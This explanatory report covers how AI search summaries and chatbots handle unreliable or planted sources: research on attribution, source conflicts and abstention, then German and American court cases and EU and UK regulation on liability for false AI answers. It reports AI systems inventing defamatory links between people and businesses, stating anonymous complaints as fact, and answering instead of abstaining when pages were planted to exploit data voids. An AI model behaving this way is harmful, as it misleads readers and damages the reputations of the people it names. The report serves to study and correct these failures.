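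The scoring models in these tests judged documents by their content, not their publisher. They can probably catch a false claim about Albert Einstein, because their training covered him at length, but they have much less information for checking a claim about an invented supplement. Training against repetition bias has a similar limit, since a model that ignores extra copies of a claim still has to assess the first one.

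### Naming the source and showing disagreement

The simplest change to the writing is to name the source in the sentence. "Thomas Germain is the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters" and "Thomas Germain's own website ranks him first" contain nearly the same information, but only the second gives the reader a reason to doubt the claim. To write the second, the model must receive the correct publisher's name along with the passage. Meta AI named *Le Point* as the source of a story that forgers had published under the magazine's name, and the attribution probably made the story more convincing. The idea that naming sources makes readers more careful is still largely a guess, and Einarsson and colleagues recommend testing it with users.

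When sources conflict, a model can merge them into one unqualified conclusion. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) calls this "source blending". *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models gloss over conflicts. It splits an answer into single claims and compares each claim with each document. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The score is the share of claims that are conflicted, so an answer with four conflicted claims out of six scores 0.67, and lower is better.

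Three models then each wrote 100 short reports from documents that disagreed. Asking for balance hardly helped. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 0.513 with no such request, 0.504 when asked to hedge and acknowledge conflicts, and 0.502 when given detailed rules. The detailed rules made Qwen3 32B slightly worse. However, these results don't prove that such instructions fail, because the measure may be unfair to a well-attributed report. If a report states that one study found a benefit and another found none, the checker may treat these as two separate claims, each of which some document contradicts.

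Whether an answer should present both sides depends on why its sources disagree. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) sorts search results into five groups: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions, outdated information and misinformation. An answer should present both sides of a difference of opinion, but use the newer figure if the older one is out of date. It is a mistake to try to reconcile a false source with the others, as some chatbots did when they presented a Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports".

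*Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) proposes another display, in which a fact-checking system shows how strongly each of its sources supports the verdict. A reader could see, for instance, that Google's results supported the verdict but Wikipedia didn't. This would work best when there are only a few sources and readers already know them.

### Declining to answer

If the only available sources are bad, the best answer may be that nobody reliable has written about the subject. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) summarises evidence that large models tend to give a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the documents are insufficient, and that their stated confidence is unreliable.

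Web search can make models more likely to answer questions that have no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of these were about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some contained a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") and others left out necessary details. Search raised the share of answerable questions that the models got right from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions that they declined to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%.

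One reason, the researchers suggest, is that people write mostly about what they know and seldom publish a page to say that something is unknown or doesn't exist. When every page a search found seemed to support an answer, the models declined to answer less than 20% of the time. When every page indicated that the question had no answer, they declined at least about 90% of the time. This would help explain why a football team's roster did so little to protect the women who looked up Daejon Love.

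Models correctly abstain a good deal more often when told that they may decline to answer. Xie and colleagues tested six models with search and found that correct abstention averaged 50.2% without this permission, 60.2% with it, and 63.4% when the instructions also included examples. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two percentage points. Adding ten documents per question stating that the question had no answer raised abstention by only 3.6 points, possibly because the search ranked those documents poorly.

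A company may still hesitate to use such instructions. A product that declines to answer more often can seem worse, because users notice a refusal immediately but often miss a false answer.

### Warnings that readers will see

An answer can include a weak source and still alert readers to its weakness if a warning appears early enough. Meta AI's answer about the supposed *Le Point* story included a warning, but anyone who read only the start would have missed it. NPR found that search summaries tended to omit such warnings.

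A warning works best in the opening sentence, because it can change how people read what follows. Li and Aral's experiment also suggests that marking the doubtful statement works better than adding links for readers to check.

Warnings can also mislead readers. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings, which they called the implied truth effect. If the same happens with AI answers, a product that flags half of its weak sources could make the other half look sound. Flagging every answer would be no better, because readers would soon ignore the warning.

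### Corrections after someone complains

Companies often fix individual answers by hand. After NPR sent its test questions to the search companies, Google told the reporters it had already updated some of the answers. DuckDuckGo said it asks users to flag bad answers and fixes them "continuously". A court can sometimes order a correction too.

Such fixes are quick, but they usually cover only what someone has reported. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that Google had removed overviews about normal results for liver blood tests after the newspaper showed that they could mislead patients. Slightly different wordings of the question still brought up an overview. After Google's AI stopped repeating Germain's hot-dog ranking, it still described the hula-hooping police officers he had invented.

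Withholding summaries for a whole type of question, as Google did after the glue incident, has a broader effect. But readers then get ordinary search results, which may be no better. Chatbots did better than pages of links in NPR's propaganda test, so replacing a good AI answer with links could leave people worse informed. Withholding summaries makes more sense when they usually fail, as Bing's did in the same test.

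Readers can't always choose whether to see AI summaries. DuckDuckGo lets people turn them off or see fewer of them. Google offers no way to opt out, and Microsoft said it was testing an opt-out through browser plug-ins.

### What the companies promise

The companies' public statements describe aims more than methods. OpenAI pointed NPR to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and directs the assistant to focus on "evidence-based information from reliable sources". Anthropic said it designs Claude to note when claims are disputed and when sources conflict or have a particular viewpoint. Meta described protections at every stage, including filtering the training data. Microsoft said it bases its answers on search results and encourages users to review the sources.

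None of these statements explains how a product identifies reliable sources, or what happens when it classifies a deceptive site as reliable. The grounding Microsoft describes does not protect against laundering. Anthropic's aim is closer to what readers need, but NPR found state-aligned sources more often in the answers where Claude failed to debunk a story.

Google and OpenAI have been similarly vague about how they counter manipulation. Companies have a fair reason to keep the details secret, since manipulators could use a published list of signals to learn what to fake. But this means outsiders can check a policy only by testing the product, which may change the following week.

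### Asking for a second look

Readers can improve an answer by asking the chatbot to check it. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, recommends asking for a "second whack" at the question by telling the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources and then give a summary. He told NPR that the second answer is usually better and that asking for one is "almost always worth doing".

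This advice rests on Caulfield's experience, but Liu, Halfaker and colleagues tested something similar. Models answered questions about common misconceptions using ten web pages. Software then flagged conflicts between the pages and each answer's claims, and the model answered again after being given a list of the conflicts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had initially got 50 of the flagged questions wrong and 171 right. On its second attempt, it corrected 37 of the wrong answers and changed five of the right ones to wrong ones. Three other models corrected between 37% and 64% of their errors and got less than 4% of their previously right answers wrong.

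The gain was smaller across all the questions, including those without conflicts. Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 84.2% to 85.2%. Instructing the models to weigh the evidence in their first answer was enough to produce part of this improvement. Each question also had only two possible answers, so a model that abandoned a wrong answer had to choose the right one. On an open question, a model that reconsidered could replace one wrong answer with another.

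The method is also slow for a search engine that has to answer at once. Comparing six claims with ten pages takes 60 judgements, and a related test took nearly ten seconds per item. Asking a chatbot one more question takes much less time, and a person can do it only for answers that matter.

A second look is least useful when most of the available pages are wrong. One question in the experiment was whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore. The model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages contradicted it. In a data void, the second search may well find the same planted page. It is then more useful to ask who published the claim, whether they gain from it, and whether anyone else reported it independently. The reader should also open at least one page the publisher doesn't control.

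Caulfield now prefers to start with chatbots or Google's AI Mode when looking for sources outside his field. He has found them useful across languages, and a chatbot once located a conspiracy theory's only debunking, which was in Turkish.

### Who decides which sources are credible?

Every method that favours credible sources needs someone to decide which sources are credible, and institutions make mistakes. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public, as a fact, that Covid-19 was not airborne. Scientists who studied airborne particles disputed this, and the organisation later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. Under Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's weights, such a scientist's blog would have scored only 0.50 even if it matched the question perfectly, with a similarity of 1. Any government page with a similarity above 0.56 would have scored higher.

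Whoever chooses the sources can also abuse that power. Einarsson and colleagues warn that an approved list concentrates editorial control in whoever maintains it, which is especially awkward for a public body during a referendum. They acknowledge that their own reviewers might seem pro-EU, and they asked the reviewers to judge sources by editorial standards instead of political position. A few AI companies choosing sources for a billion users would have far more influence than any newspaper editor, and the owners of a site they rated poorly might never find out why it had lost its readers.

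These are good reasons for caution, but a system with no credibility ratings still favours some sources over others. It ranks pages by how well they match the question, which helps anyone who writes a page to fit it. In a data void, the person who planted a false page may be the one deciding which sources people see.

One alternative is to judge the evidence instead of the source. Ideally, an outsider with a good argument would win this way. But the appearance of rigour easily misleads models, as Pradhan and Goley found with impossible statistics, and most readers can't assess a medical trial either. For now, a source's record is still a useful shortcut on subjects where the reader or the model can't check the argument directly.

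Software could also estimate credibility without human raters. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores each document by how well it agrees with the others, on the theory that credible documents tend to agree. The objection to the committee still applies, because a correct source can disagree with the majority, and copies of a press release agree with each other even if the release is wrong.

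Judging credibility by topic answers more of the objection. Instead of one weight for all blogs, a system would use a weight for this writer on this subject:

score = similarity × weight for the source on this topic

An aerosol scientist's blog might then get 0.90 on how viruses travel through air and 0.40 on tax law, while a health agency might get a high weight on vaccination schedules and a lower one on the physics of droplets. Yao and colleagues also recommend moving towards topic-specific measures. This approach requires far more ratings. Someone also has to recognise expertise in a new field before it has established institutions, which is when outsiders are most likely to be right.

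A system can also limit the damage from a wrong rating by giving a low-rated source less weight instead of removing it. Deng and colleagues point out that discarding documents can lose relevant information. For example, an answer could follow the health agency but also name several specialists who dispute its position and state their field. That would have served readers well in March 2020. It is hard to give space to a serious dissenter without giving the same space to every crank, but topic-specific ratings would help with that too.

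Einarsson and colleagues suggest having independent experts label sources and having the AI service display those labels. They also suggest letting users choose, before asking, which sites or kinds of source the system may use. Someone researching a disease could limit it to medical journals, and someone looking for a local band could allow forums. Few mainstream products offer such a control. People who want their beliefs confirmed could use it to exclude sources that contradict them, though they would at least know that they had chosen the sources themselves.

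## Who is legally responsible for a false AI summary?

A company that refuses to correct an AI answer may have to defend it in court, where the outcome depends largely on whether the answer counts as the company's own statement or someone else's. The law in Europe and the United States mostly treats a list of search results as other people's words. According to UTS (2026), a search engine in Europe is liable for a page it lists only if somebody has reported an obvious legal violation and the company has failed to act. A newspaper has no such protection for its own articles. An AI summary is hard to classify because the company's model writes it using other people's pages.

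German courts use the concept of a *Störer*, or "disturber", someone who must stop an infringement whether or not they were at fault. A direct disturber causes the infringement, while an indirect one contributes to someone else's. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that a search engine that merely helps people find pages has only limited duties, because nobody could run one if they had to check every page first. A search engine that adopts the content as its own is a direct disturber and loses this protection.

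### A publisher confused with another company

Verlagshaus24 is the online shop of a Munich publishing house. In January 2026, a Google search for its name and the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested, produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". According to the overview, the shop was known for dubious business practices, lured customers into subscription traps and often changed its name so that people couldn't trace it. The overview also advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. Six days later, another overview described bills for "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls that many customers couldn't remember.

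The publishing house and its subsidiary GeraMond, which mainly publishes books and magazines on technology and history, asked a court to stop Google. The judgment, LG München I (2026), compares the overviews with their sources. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different business, and it didn't mention the publishers. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with that business. The second overview gave "Medienverlag24" as another name for Verlagshaus24.

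Other claims did have some basis on the web. Google presented the court with reviews and forum posts by customers who complained of undelivered subscriptions, unjustified payment reminders and poor service. Google's system therefore erred in two ways, by inventing a connection between businesses and by stating anonymous complaints as fact.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form. A similar overview appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

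### Why the court held Google directly liable

On 28 May 2026 the Munich court attributed the statements in the AI overviews to Google, because Google had chosen to offer the AI and controlled its algorithms. Google had argued that it only displayed other people's information and was at most an indirect disturber. The court found that, unlike a list of links, the overviews contained newly worded answers to the question, organised the material under new headings and included advice. They also contained claims that appeared in none of the sources.

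The court did not accept that the reasons for protecting search engines also apply to the AI overviews. People need search engines to find things on the web, but they can use the web without AI summaries. Google can't investigate every page it lists, but it can check its own summary against the pages behind it.

Google replied that readers could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the overview to a newspaper headline. A publisher is liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article corrects it. The court added that the overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. Browsing data suggests that hardly any readers do.

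The court also argued that some people would otherwise have nobody to sue. The owners of the linked websites never accused the publishers of anything, so the publishers had no claim against them. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the victim of a less obvious fabricated claim would have no remedy.

The court put the burden of proof on Google for the claims that resembled customer reviews, because those claims could seriously damage a business. Reviews by unknown users were not enough to show that the claims were true, and Google hadn't shown that its AI had checked them. Google had adopted the reviews by turning them into its own statements. This part of the judgment matters most for weak sources because it applies even when a claim did come from the web.

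The court prohibited Google from repeating eight claims about the publishing house and seven about GeraMond, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It also ordered Google to pay 80% of the court costs. The publishers lost on two points. They had not shown that it was false to link them with a debt-collection firm, and the court found that neither overview accused them of selling subscriptions dishonestly and collecting debts. The second finding is odd, because the last sentence of the first overview, reproduced in the judgment, warns of a "known scheme" to do exactly that.

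### Is the ruling final?

The Munich ruling is an interim injunction, not a final decision, and Google said it would appeal. techhelp.ca's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* relays a Reuters report that Google considers the case to be about narrow, specific errors, not how AI Overviews basically work. In a statement added to *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google told The Decoder that it designs the overviews to "reflect" information already on the web. That is a weak answer to the invented connection, which wasn't on the web, but a better answer to the complaints.

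A second German court has since followed Munich. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes an order that the Aachen Regional Court issued on 24 September 2026 over Google's AI Mode. A hospital doctor had learned from a colleague that searching for his name with the German word for "suspension" produced false claims about him. *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that the answer said he had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his job and received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion. The AI had apparently attached his name to a case involving another former senior employee of the same hospital, although the linked newspaper articles didn't name him.

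The doctor complained to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter also failed. The court issued its order less than four weeks after the doctor's first complaint. It found that Google could easily have checked, and that Google's own AI would have detected the mistake if given the doctor's objections. The court may have been too confident about that, since models that recheck an answer correct many of their errors but not all. The order is interim, and Google can still object to it.

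German courts had already applied similar reasoning to another company's AI. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*, the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim order in September 2025 barring xAI from spreading a false statement about the association Campact through Grok's account on X.

### Summaries that stay close to their sources

Google won a case in Berlin four days after the Munich ruling. A perfume company had objected to AI texts that directed people to cheaper "scent twins" of its brands. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that the court found no trademark infringement, partly because the texts closely followed the ordinary search results and linked each statement to one of them. The court thought a reasonably attentive user would see the texts as search results rather than as Google's own advertising.

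Trademark law and the law on reputation apply different tests, so the decisions don't directly conflict. The law firm SKW Schwarz concludes that a company is more likely to be liable the further a summary goes beyond its sources. If later courts adopt that test, a company would face less legal risk from accurately summarizing an unreliable source than from misrepresenting a reliable one. The Munich court's treatment of the customer reviews suggests otherwise. A higher court will probably have to decide how much protection a company gets when its AI accurately repeats an unreliable page.

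### Section 230 and the American lawsuits

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It doesn't protect a service from liability for information it helped create. *Large libel models ruling in Germany allowing liability against Google AI* argues that a company whose program writes a new false accusation has created it, at least in part, so the law doesn't protect the company.

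That argument is strongest when the AI invented the claim. If an AI answer accurately repeats a defamatory forum post, the company can argue that the forum user provided the harmful information and the AI merely shortened it. American law may therefore also treat repeating a source's false claim more leniently than inventing one. No US court appears to have settled how Section 230 applies to AI answers.

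A lawsuit in Minnesota could test who is legally responsible for a false AI summary. Late in 2024, the solar contractor Wolf River Electric noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that the customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but never Wolf River. Google's correction tools didn't help, and Wolf River filed its lawsuit in March 2025.

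According to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, Wolf River alleges that Google cited numerous sources and that none of them reported such a lawsuit. If this is right, Google will find it hard to blame another publisher for the claim. Google responded publicly that mistakes can happen with any new technology and that it had acted quickly to fix this one. The case moved from state to federal court in 2025, but no court appears to have ruled since then on whether Google defamed the company.

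OpenAI has already won a defamation case over a ChatGPT answer. In 2023, ChatGPT generated a false claim for the journalist Frederick Riehl that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without relying on Section 230. It found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had displayed warnings about its limits and Riehl soon established that the story was untrue. The court also found that Walters had shown neither fault by OpenAI nor any harm he could recover damages for.

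The Georgia and Munich courts seem to disagree about whether readers should know to distrust AI, but the facts of the cases were also very different. Riehl saw warnings and didn't believe the answer, while the Munich overviews had no warning about their reliability. Wolf River claims to have lost customers who believed Google's answers. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac also claims to have lost work. He sued Google after an AI Overview falsely identified him as a sex offender and a venue cancelled his concert, according to the OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026).

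### What regulators can require

A regulator can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest search engines must be more open about how their ranking works and must assess and reduce the risks they create (Meyer and Rempe, 2025). The law lists risks to elections, public health and fundamental rights, among others. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaching these duties.

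The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections apply these duties to AI answers. They recommend that companies base AI-generated election information on reliable sources where possible, warn users that it may contain errors, and name the specific sources used. A company can choose other measures if it shows that they are equally effective. Because these duties concern risks to society, they are better suited to a pattern of false voting information than to a single inaccurate biography. A company can also name its sources, as the guidelines recommend, and still cite a campaign site that poses as a local newspaper.

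In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority gave Google's search business "strategic market status" in October 2025. The decision covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, but not the Gemini assistant. It lets the authority set rules for how Google treats users and publishers, and fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them. In January 2026 the authority proposed requiring Google to credit publishers properly in AI results and to let them keep their work out of those results.

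The authority's purpose is fair competition, so these proposals deal with accuracy only indirectly. Proper credit would help readers see where a claim came from. But the opt-out could create new data voids and make answers worse if careful publishers use it to protect their traffic while people with something to sell leave their pages available.

### What liability encourages companies to do

The Munich and Aachen rulings give Google a good reason to check summaries against their sources. This check could have caught the false connection in Munich and the doctor's name in Aachen. It would not have caught the laundered reviews, because Google would have needed to judge whether an anonymous complaint was good evidence.

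A company might spend the money on handling complaints instead. The Munich court suggested that a company might have to check a statement only after somebody reports it, but didn't decide the question because the publishers had reported theirs twice. Under such a rule, an error could stay up until the victim found it. Quietly changing the text wouldn't end the company's liability, though. The court still saw a risk that the claims would be repeated, because Google hadn't signed an agreement to pay a penalty if they were and its algorithms might produce them again.

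Adding warnings is another easy response. Warnings helped OpenAI in its Georgia case, so other companies have a reason to attach a general disclaimer to every answer. They could also name the source in the sentence, for example by writing that several anonymous reviewers reported undelivered magazines. But naming the source might not always protect them in Germany, where the Munich order prohibits spreading the false claims as well as making them.

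Google could also stop showing overviews for any search that combines a name with a word like "scam". This would prevent some serious errors, but it would also remove true warnings. A dishonest business could exploit the burden of proof by complaining about an accurate summary and counting on Google to delete it rather than defend it. Readers could still find the reviews in ordinary search results. How common each of these responses will become is a guess, since nobody seems to have measured whether AI Overviews changed after the rulings.

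Defamation law also encourages caution about false accusations but not about false praise, because a company won't sue over an AI answer that falsely praises it. The AI Overview that called Daejon Love an NFL player gave him no reason to complain, and the women it may have misled couldn't have sued for damage to their own reputations.

### Falsehoods that name nobody

The Munich publishers could sue because the overviews named them. Nobody could bring such a claim over glue on pizza or an invented eye disease. Many of the errors that could hurt people most, such as bad advice about a head injury or a medicine, also damage no one's reputation.

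Competition law may offer one way to sue over a false AI summary. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* describes a September 2025 case in Frankfurt in which plastic surgeons sued over an AI Overview about penis enlargement. They lost because the court found that the text, read as a whole, was not false. But the judges thought a false overview could unfairly obstruct competitors, since people who read it may not visit other websites. This route is for businesses that lose visitors, so a patient who follows the false advice can't use it.

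Consumer associations can sometimes sue on the public's behalf. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation, took a cosmetic clinic to court over answers from the chatbot on its website. Such a case is easier to bring against a business whose own chatbot promotes its services than against a search engine answering a general question.

A reader who suffers a physical injury might try a product liability claim, but in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that wrong advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. In that case, an Austrian newspaper had recommended applying grated horseradish for two to five hours to relieve pain, when it should have written minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. New EU rules, which cover products put on sale after 9 December 2026, count software as a product but still exclude information. The courts will have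 to decide whether an AI answer is software or information.
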